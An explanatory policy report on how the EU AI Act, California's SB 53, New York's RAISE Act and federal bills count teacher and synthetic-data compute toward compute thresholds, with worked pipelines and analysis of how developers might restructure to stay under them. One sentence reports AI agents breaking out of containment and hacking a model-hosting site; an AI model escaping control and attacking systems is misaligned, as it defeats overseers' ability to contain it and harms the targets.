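# How rules for counting distillation compute change AI development and markets

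## Compute thresholds and the rules for counting teacher compute

A compute threshold in an AI law is the amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. Depending on the law, the developer must test the model for serious dangers, report accidents, guard the model against theft or publish an account of how it manages risk. The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. A modern AI chip performs hundreds of trillions of them every second. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

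Training compute is easy to count when a company trains one model from scratch on text that people wrote. It is harder to count when a larger model generated part of the text. Building the larger model took a great deal of computation, running it to produce the text took more, and some of its ability passes into the smaller model. Lawmakers have to decide how much of this earlier computation to include in the smaller model's total. They could include none of it, all of it, or something in between, and the resulting totals for the same model can differ by a factor of more than ten. Since the total determines whether legal duties apply, each counting rule also gives developers a reason to organise their work differently.

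Regulators count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as training compute, mostly because they have no better measure. The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it cannot draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. It argues that training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves open the option of changing its approach. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) repeat a similar argument from earlier governance research, that compute tracks capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

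The case depends on the number staying tied to what the model can do. Training on another model's output loosens the tie.

### Teachers, students and synthetic data

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer goes through text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. People used to write most of that text. Synthetic data is training material that a model produced.

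Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may train on the teacher's text, much as it would on a web page, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs. Both methods require running the teacher. Developers commonly generate more text than they need and discard the weaker part, so the student may train on only a fraction of what the teacher generated.

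Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, as an example of how much a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek put V3's direct development cost at under $6 million. It also reported that distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had significantly improved V3, but the $6 million did not include the cost of making R1. Casper and colleagues could not determine the size of the omission, because DeepSeek's original R1 paper did not report that model's cost, and the $6 million measures money rather than FLOP. DeepSeek also trained the released version of R1 from V3's own base model, so the relationship between the two is more complicated than teacher and student.

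### Two formulas

Two rules of thumb give the compute counts for the most common kind of language model. P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

Generation FLOP ≈ 2 × P × D

The factors come from the number of operations the network performs for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Generating text requires only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change. It computes one set of quantities for the parameters and another for the signals that travel between layers, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

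Training on a token therefore takes three times as much compute as generating it, if the same model does both. But teachers are usually larger than their students, which can reverse the ratio. A teacher with 400 billion parameters uses 800 billion FLOP to generate a token, while a student with 30 billion parameters uses 180 billion FLOP to train on it.

The Commission gives the training formula in its guidelines but warns that it suits only models that are dense, meaning every parameter is used to process every token, and large relative to the length of text they process at once. One worked example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In its annex on training compute, the Commission gives no separate formula for generation, but it tells developers to count the forward passes that produce synthetic data, and the factor of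 two follows from that. The estimate is slightly low when the teacher processes long prompts before generating text, because each prompt token also takes a forward pass.

Companies may also calculate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak they achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half of peak speed, that gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Every operation counts the same, regardless of its numerical precision.

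### The counting rules and the reference pipeline

Suppose a developer trained its own teacher, with 400 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. By the training formula, this took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer uses the teacher to generate 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and keeps the better 5 trillion. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, made up of those 5 trillion and 15 trillion from other sources. This takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are illustrative, and later sections call this example the reference pipeline.

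What the student's regulatory total comes to depends on the counting rule, meaning the rule that says which computation goes into it.

A *student-only rule* counts only the computation used to train the student. It leaves out the computation used to train the teacher and to generate the teacher's text.

A *generation rule* adds generation compute, the FLOP that the teacher uses to produce training data, including data that the developer later discards. The rule excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

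An *inheritance rule* adds everything: the student's training, the generation compute and the whole of the teacher's training.

A *sharing rule* starts from the same sum but divides the teacher's compute, for both training and generation, among its students. If ten students learn from the same teacher and the same 10 trillion tokens, the rule assigns each a tenth of 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Lawmakers can add a *public-data exemption* to a rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The exemption excludes this compute when anyone can obtain the data, so publishing a dataset removes its generation compute from the student model's total.

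| Counting rule | Student's training | Generation | Teacher's training | Total FLOP | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | none | none | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Generation | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | none | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Generation, with public-data exemption and a published dataset | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | exempt | none | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Inheritance | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.96 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
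| Sharing, ten students | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The student has the same parameters and abilities in every row, so whether it crosses the EU's threshold depends only on the counting rule.

The inheritance total is almost six times the threshold and the student-only total is barely a third of it, so modest changes to the pipeline would not move either across. The generation total exceeds the threshold by only 16% and the sharing total falls short by 8%, so the details of a counting rule can change whether they cross it. If a rule counted only the 5 trillion tokens that the developer kept, generation compute would halve to 4 × 10²⁴ and the total would drop to 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

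No total in the table reaches 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, but the counting rule would matter there for a larger pipeline. If every quantity in the pipeline were multiplied by the same factor, the inheritance total would pass 10²⁶ at a factor of about 1.7, the generation total at about 8.6, and the student-only total at about 28. Between about 1.7 and 28, a lawmaker's choice of rule decides whether the law covers the student.

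Each rule can also give misleading totals. Inheritance adds the full 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a student's total whether the student learned from a few thousand of the teacher's tokens or from trillions. Under sharing, a student's total falls whenever the developer trains another sibling, although the student itself has not changed. A generation rule counts the same compute for a token from a well-trained teacher as for one from a poorly trained teacher of equal size. The student-only rule does not distinguish a student with an excellent teacher from a model with no teacher.

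### The European Union: generation, with an exemption for public data

EU law comes closest to a generation rule with a public-data exemption. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities counted toward this total. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exempt compute used to generate publicly accessible data, on the ground that such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the web.

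The guidelines also let developers leave out the compute used to train distillation teachers, which the Commission calls "parent models", along with several other items such as the training of reward models. This is in tension with the guidelines' general principle that companies should account for all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, since a teacher's training plainly does. The Commission explains why it exempts public data but gives no reason for exempting teachers. One possible reason is that the developer of a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP will often have separate duties for that model, as the reference teacher's developer would if it put the teacher on the European market.

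Under the EU's approach, a developer who starts a new model from existing weights (the bulk of a model's parameters), or merges the weights of several models, has to add the compute that went into training them. A developer who instead trains on another model's outputs has to add only the compute used to produce those outputs. If the reference student had started as a trimmed-down copy of the teacher, its total would have included the teacher's 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

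The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally regards a model that can generate language as "general-purpose". This brings lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. For models below the systemic-risk category, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which excludes the teacher's compute. The stricter counting rule in the same guidelines applies only to systemic risk. The reference student, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well over the lower threshold under either rule.

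The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. From August 2, 2026, enforcement can include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other criteria. The guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by up to 30%, a wider margin than the 16% by which the reference student exceeds the threshold.

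It is not entirely clear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since 2025. It promised to review them when experience or technology required, and it had reason to by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, and the Commission had not committed to one. A July 30 legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules as published on July 18, 2026, but the Commission's document is dated July 18, 2025. The Commission may have published a new version exactly a year later, but Mayer Brown more likely got the year wrong.

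### California and New York: student-only, after a brief experiment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and rewarding the successful ones.) The definition does not mention teachers or synthetic data, so it most closely matches the student-only rule. A regulator could argue that "computing power used to train" a model includes the power used to generate its training data, but that would be a strained reading, particularly because the European recital explicitly mentions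 data generation and the Californian definition does not.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the original act covered two kinds of models. The first was any model built with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute. The second was any model produced from one of those through knowledge distillation, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

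Under the New York clause, the student took on the teacher's legal status. No compute was added up, so this was not strictly a counting rule. In practice the result would have been close to that of an inheritance rule with the same threshold, since any student that inherits more than 10²⁶ FLOP is over the threshold from the start. The two rules differ when the teacher is just below the threshold. If the teacher is at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an inheritance rule adds the student's own training compute and can put the student over 10²⁶, whereas the New York clause would not have covered that student. It would not have covered the reference student either, because that student's teacher is at less than half of 10²⁶.

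The $5 million floor did not solve the counting problem either. At half of peak speed, the reference student's own training would take about 2 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, and the teacher's generation would add about $9 million. A student like this one, with a teacher large enough to trigger the clause, would therefore exceed the floor if generation counted, but not if only the final training run did.

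The distillation clause lasted about three months. Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it, and on March 27, 2026 she signed the amended version, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators dropped the clause and the $100 million condition and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. New York's rule, like California's, is now closest to the student-only rule. Cooley presents the clause's removal as one of many changes that brought the act into line with SB 53, including the removal of an audit requirement and of a ban on unreasonably risky deployments. Cooley does not suggest that anyone had tried to apply the clause and found it unworkable, so its removal is weak evidence about whether such a clause could work.

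Both states look at the company as well as the model. The heavier duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including further reporting requirements, and Cooley notes that California's law has no similar grant. New York's regulator would therefore have clearer authority than California's to ask developers to report generation compute. How California carries out its law still matters well outside the state, as Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

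### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has passed no frontier AI law but is considering three serious bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, closely follows California's approach. It sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definitions contain no distillation clause. As in the states, a developer who modifies existing weights must count the compute used to train them, but a developer who trains a new student model on another model's outputs does not have to count that other model's training compute.

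The July text would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so if small distilled models turned out to be dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them. The text also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding three years. That spending would include the cost of running a teacher, even if the FLOP count leaves out the teacher's compute. But a company must train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to be a frontier developer at all, so the spending test can narrow the law's coverage but cannot extend it to a company whose models all stay below that threshold.

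Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, as Targeted News Service recorded. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, reached the discussion draft stage the same week. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three proposals by who would test models, who could block a release and how soon the powers would start, but they do not discuss how any of the proposals would count a teacher's compute. The November announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions neither distillation nor a compute threshold.

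The SAFE AI draft could still need a counting rule. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and a limit on it would raise the question of whether a teacher model's compute counts towards the student model's total.

A bill in Congress would help AI companies share information about "distillation attacks", in which foreign rivals train student models on an American model's outputs without permission (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill treats distillation as a security threat to the teacher's owner, which is a separate issue from how the student is regulated.

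### How much of a project to count

A disagreement about what the count should measure underlies these legal texts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published an issue brief on measuring training compute in May 2024. Casper and colleagues, who criticize the brief, report that it would let developers adapt the calculation to context and count only end-to-end training. They say developers could also leave out recomputation (computing an intermediate result twice to save memory) and discarded branches (training runs that a company starts and then abandons). As they describe it, the Forum's approach is closest to the student-only rule and would put the reference student at 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

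This way of counting has some merit. Recomputation doesn't change the finished model, so a rule that included it could give two identical models different totals just because one company was short of memory. The Commission also excludes recomputation. A final training run also has a definite start and end, unlike the research that leads up to it.

Casper and colleagues start from how developers will behave once a threshold exists. Their first principle is to count all the technical costs and compute that a developer expends in making a model, including the compute used to train a teacher. They quote the economist Jón Danielsson's remark that statistical relationships break down when policy relies on them. Compute has tracked capability in the past partly because nobody had a legal reason to separate the two. By this reasoning, developers will move as much work as they can into any exempt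 category.

This prediction is reasonable, but the paper contains no case of a company rearranging its training to stay under a legal threshold. DeepSeek's $6 million was a published cost figure, unrelated to compliance. The paper also acknowledges that its principle is unclear in some cases. Basic research may contribute to many models at once, and the paper gives no formula for dividing it among them. It proposes only that developers be required to explain their accounting in an itemised report.

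They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either one would trigger the law. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could stay under a single threshold by changing the mix. For large models, the original RAISE Act instead applied only above both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so a developer could avoid it by staying below either threshold.

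Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets from others for free, so a student does not always inherit its teacher's training compute. The reference student's total depends on where its teacher came from. If the developer trained the teacher itself, the count is at least 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus any abandoned runs. If the developer downloaded somebody else's open model and ran it to produce the data, the count excludes the teacher's training and falls to 1.16 × 10²⁵. If it downloaded a finished dataset, only the student's own 3.6 × 10²⁴ counts. The proposal is less clear about a developer who pays to query another company's closed model. Casper and colleagues want purchases counted and would accept an estimate of the compute behind the queries, but they do not say whether to add a share of the seller's training compute.

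## When a threshold makes restructuring worthwhile

A developer can usually work out a planned model's total compute before training begins, because the formulas need only model sizes and token counts. Lawmakers value that predictability. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which governs the yearly state review of SB 53's definitions, requires reviewers to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, with the aim of letting developers know sooner. Early notice is fair to developers, but it also lets a company that expects to land slightly over the threshold change its plans while changes are still cheap.

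### The developer's decision

The duties arrive all at once. At 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a model escapes the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and at 1.01 × 10²⁵ its developer faces everything that comes with it. Economists call such a jump a notch. Near a notch, a small change in the count can save the whole cost of the duties, so a developer gains by restructuring when

C > R + q × F

where C is the cost of the duties, R is the cost of restructuring, q is the chance that the regulator discovers the restructuring and rejects the lower count, and F is what the developer then loses.

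C includes staff time, outside testers and better security. It also includes delay, disclosure and legal exposure, which are harder to estimate and may well be larger. A developer's other models affect how much of C it can avoid. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the National Law Review. It remains one even if it keeps its next model below the threshold. Doing so mostly saves it the transparency report that it must publish with each new or substantially modified frontier model.

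R covers engineering work and any loss of quality, and it depends heavily on the counting rule. Under a generation rule, the reference student is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the EU threshold, and its developer could close the gap by generating slightly under 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. That would lower the computing bill, and the only real drawback would be having less text to choose from. Under an inheritance rule, the teacher's training alone is almost five times the threshold, so no reduction in tokens would bring the student under it.

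The last term, q × F, is the expected penalty. The probability q depends on the information, staff and legal powers the regulator has for checking reported counts. F includes the fine, the damage to the developer's reputation and the burden of meeting the duties it had tried to avoid. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, while the EU's can reach 3% of global turnover. But if a law permits the restructuring, there is nothing to punish, so the term drops to about zero.

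Lawmakers have the most direct control over C. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a threshold should only pick out models for notification and closer study, whose results should inform which safety measures the developer needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats the threshold as a filter. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, few developers will redesign a training run to avoid it. The incentive to redesign grows when lawmakers attach costly obligations directly to the threshold.

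By that standard, California's current law is fairly light. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, the Governor of California published recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers and possible caps on AI that designs its own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators attached these to the 10²⁶ compute threshold, C would rise a great deal. But the announcement also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, which would give no company a reason to stay under the threshold.

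### Real, organisational and reporting responses

A developer that decides to lower its count can do so in three quite different ways.

In a *real response*, the developer changes the pipeline, perhaps by using a smaller teacher or generating less text. The threshold may therefore lead the developer to build a less capable student, which lawmakers may accept. A real response counts as gaming only if it reduces total compute without reducing the student's capability.

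In an *organisational response*, the developer keeps the same pipeline but has another company run part of it. For example, a subsidiary or a data vendor runs the teacher, and the student's developer buys the text. The same chips may perform the same operations in the same building. Economists have studied manufacturers that similarly shift polluting work to suppliers. Whether splitting the pipeline lowers the compute count depends on whether the law adds together the work of separate companies.

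A *reporting response* changes only how a developer describes its work. The developer might classify a long teacher run as a research experiment, or choose the lowest of several defensible compute estimates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that training compute has no agreed measurement standard and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large, general body of text).

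This ambiguity used to matter less. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and later stages of training, and regulations often don't count the compute these use. Even the EU's more detailed guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, which leaves some leeway.

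Organisational and reporting responses don't change the model, so they are gaming if their main purpose is to lower the compute count. Real responses are harder to judge, because a developer that uses a smaller teacher may only be trying to save money.

### Thresholds in labour, tax and merger law

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of those laws using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In its model, better managers run larger firms, so the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. If the laws are costly, some firms that would have grown a little beyond 50 employees will stop at 49, leaving a bulge just below the threshold and a gap above it. The size of this distortion indicates how much firms will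 give up to avoid the laws.

The estimated cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees, that is slightly more than one worker's annual wages, yet this modest cost visibly changed the distribution of firm sizes. The wider damage is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, using data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely and above 5% if they could not fall. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

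Any of the three kinds of response can cause bunching, so a bulge at 49 does not show how the firms got there. Some may have stopped hiring, others may have put new workers in a second company, and others may have under-reported their staff.

*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem, 2013) studies income tax in Pakistan, where passing certain income levels raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Somebody who earned slightly more could therefore take home less. Tax records showed large, sharp bunching just below these levels. Yet most taxpayers just above them, who would have been better off earning less, did not reduce their income. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions, such as the effort of noticing the jump and adjusting to it. In the inequality, frictions are part of R. They are probably smaller for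 an AI company, which plans a large training run well in advance and has lawyers to read the rules, so AI developers might respond more readily than Pakistani taxpayers did.

American merger law provides evidence of how companies respond to exemptions. Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. In 2001 an amendment raised this threshold from $15 million to $50 million. It changed which mergers companies had to report, but not which were legal. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how newly exempt deals changed after 2001 with how other deals changed over the same period. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding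 to weaker scrutiny. *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later paper on dialysis clinics, explains that governments can't block mergers they don't see.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) accepts that raising the limit increased the number of mergers, but objects that the word "stealth" implies bad intent and harm to competition. Wollmann acknowledged that the data could not show that the additional mergers were anticompetitive. Wollmann's 2019 study doesn't measure whether companies lowered deal prices to stay under the limit, so it is not evidence of bunching.

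Wollmann's study is relevant to AI because an exempt activity grew once companies knew that nobody would look at it, and no one had to falsify a number. The closest parallel would be a rise in distillation under a student-only rule, or in published synthetic data under a public-data exemption. But companies also have other reasons to distill, so without a comparison group like Wollmann's, it would be hard to tell how much of a rise the law caused.

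### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI has far fewer large models than France has firms, so a bulge in their sizes would be harder to detect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 exceeded 10²⁶ as of April 2025, which leaves about 28 between the two thresholds. If each tenfold range of compute holds about the same number of models, as Kumar and Manning's forecasting method roughly implies, the range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ would contain two or three. A count of six or more would look like bunching, but it would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The compute estimates are also too rough to place models reliably in such a narrow range.

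Because there are few developers, the regulator can get to know each one, which a labour inspector cannot do with every French firm. But it also means that a single restructured pipeline could remove a noticeable share of the models that a law was meant to cover.

AI companies also benefit commercially from being seen as frontier developers, because customers, investors and researchers are drawn to the company with the strongest model. Few people care whether a French manufacturer has 49 employees or 50. This reputational benefit should discourage companies from getting under a threshold by making a model worse, but it does much less to discourage gaming. Customers pay for what a model can do and rarely know its FLOP count, so a company that distils a strong student with a low compute total keeps the reputation and avoids the duties. A company can also have one flagship model well above the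 threshold and a family of students below it.

A French firm can remain at 49 employees for decades, but a developer that stayed at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would soon be using a small fraction of the compute its rivals use. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models. Better algorithms, however, keep increasing what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after 27 months as 7.2 × 10²⁵ did at the start. A developer that stays under a fixed threshold therefore falls behind the frontier, but it could still build a model that lawmakers would once have considered dangerous enough to regulate.

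### Whether the present thresholds bind

A threshold is economically binding if some developer would have trained a different model without it. Compliance costs are one way to judge how likely this is, but there are few good public estimates of them for frontier developers, so the best available check is a rough comparison with what these companies spend.

Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $4.5 million an hour. A hypothetical compliance staff of 50, at $500,000 each, would cost $25 million a year, which is less than six hours of that spending. California's maximum fine for a single violation equals about 13 minutes of it. A company this size would be foolish to accept a noticeably worse model just to save on compliance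 staff. It might accept one to avoid a long delay or a ban on release, and several of the proposals before Congress and in California would make such delays or bans more likely.

Generating the reference student's data and training the student would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour. For a smaller company, even a $5 million compliance bill would be a serious addition to that. Revenue tests in California and New York exempt such companies from the heavier duties, but the EU's systemic-risk category has no such test. If any company has a reason to restructure today, it is most likely a mid-sized one that sells in Europe, plans a model near 10²⁵ FLOP and uses someone else's teacher. A company that trained its own large teacher may already have systemic-risk duties for that model, in which case keeping the student out of the category would save it less.

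The number of models above each line is a weaker guide. Many developers have crossed 10²⁵, but the roughly 30 models in Kumar and Manning's count appeared before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so they don't show much about whether developers cross willingly now. Bertuzzi's April 2026 forecast of tens of models above the line suggests that the duties have not deterred most large developers. Kumar and Manning projected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. They warned that these figures could be too high if regulation makes releasing such models less attractive, but they had no evidence that this was happening. Epoch AI notes that counts could also be too low, because as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, more of the models above it are minor ones that its database may miss.

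The 10²⁶ threshold now seems to cover fewer leading models than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, mentions a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pre-training. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶, while several of its Opus models did not.

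These low counts are not evidence of gaming. Compute is expensive, so any developer would like to get the same capability from less of it, whether or not a law exists. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that would lower the counts by itself. Anthropic also had little to gain under SB 53 from lowering its counts. If even one of its models was above 10²⁶, as the word "most" suggests, the company was a frontier developer regardless of the others. A model somewhat below 10²⁶ can also be far above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To show gaming, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic would have used more compute, or counted it differently, without the thresholds.

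The disclosure does show that a law can lose coverage without anyone trying to escape it. Some of the year's strongest models fell below the American threshold because training became more efficient. It is unclear from the LessWrong thread whether Anthropic's figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data, and it probably excludes the compute used to train any teacher model. A model under 10²⁶ by Anthropic's count could therefore be over it under a generation or inheritance rule.

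No documented case shows a developer restructuring its training to stay under an AI compute threshold, but that is only weak evidence that none has. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August. A company that had moved its data generation to a vendor, or described a teacher run as research, would also have little reason to announce it.

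## Choosing the teacher's size, its output and the number of students

A developer can try to lower a student's compute count by using a smaller teacher, having the teacher generate less text, or training more students from it. The counting rule determines which of these works. Whether a change amounts to gaming the rule depends on how much capability the student loses.

### The largest teacher each rule allows

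Training the reference student takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves 6.4 × 10²⁴ under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for whatever part of the teacher's computation the rule counts. Under the generation rule, a teacher with P parameters uses 2 × P × 10¹³ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, so P can be at most 320 billion. The inheritance rule also counts the teacher's training on 20 trillion tokens. Each parameter then adds seven times as much to the count, so the limit drops to about 46 billion parameters, not many more than the student has.

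| Counting rule | Largest teacher if it generates 10 trillion tokens | Largest teacher if it generates 5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Student-only | no limit | no limit |
| Generation | 320 billion parameters | 640 billion |
| Inheritance | 46 billion | 49 billion |
| Sharing, nine students | 411 billion | 443 billion |

Halving the generated text doubles the limit under the generation rule but makes little difference under the inheritance rule, where the teacher's training makes up most of the total. Under the sharing rule, each extra student raises the limit by about 46 billion parameters.

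The generation limit allows a larger teacher if the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Generation compute depends on these active parameters, so a teacher that stays within 320 billion of them could have several times as many parameters in total.

The reference pipeline also generates an unusually large amount of text for the size of its student. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case. In the reference pipeline, generation takes more than twice as much compute as the student's training. At phi-4's ratio, the reference student's total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its developer would not need to use a smaller teacher under a generation rule.

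### How much a better teacher helps

The most detailed evidence on teacher size comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. It then fitted a formula to nearly 700 distillation runs. The formula predicts the student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

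Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (A / P^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. P and D are the student's parameters and training tokens, and the other letters in the bracket are positive constants that the team estimated from the runs. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. G reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

G = [1 + (Lₜ / (d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c × f) / Lₜ^k

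L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c, d, f and k are further estimated constants. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but G rises. At first the fall in Lₜ has the larger effect and the student improves, but past some point the rise in G outweighs it, and improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

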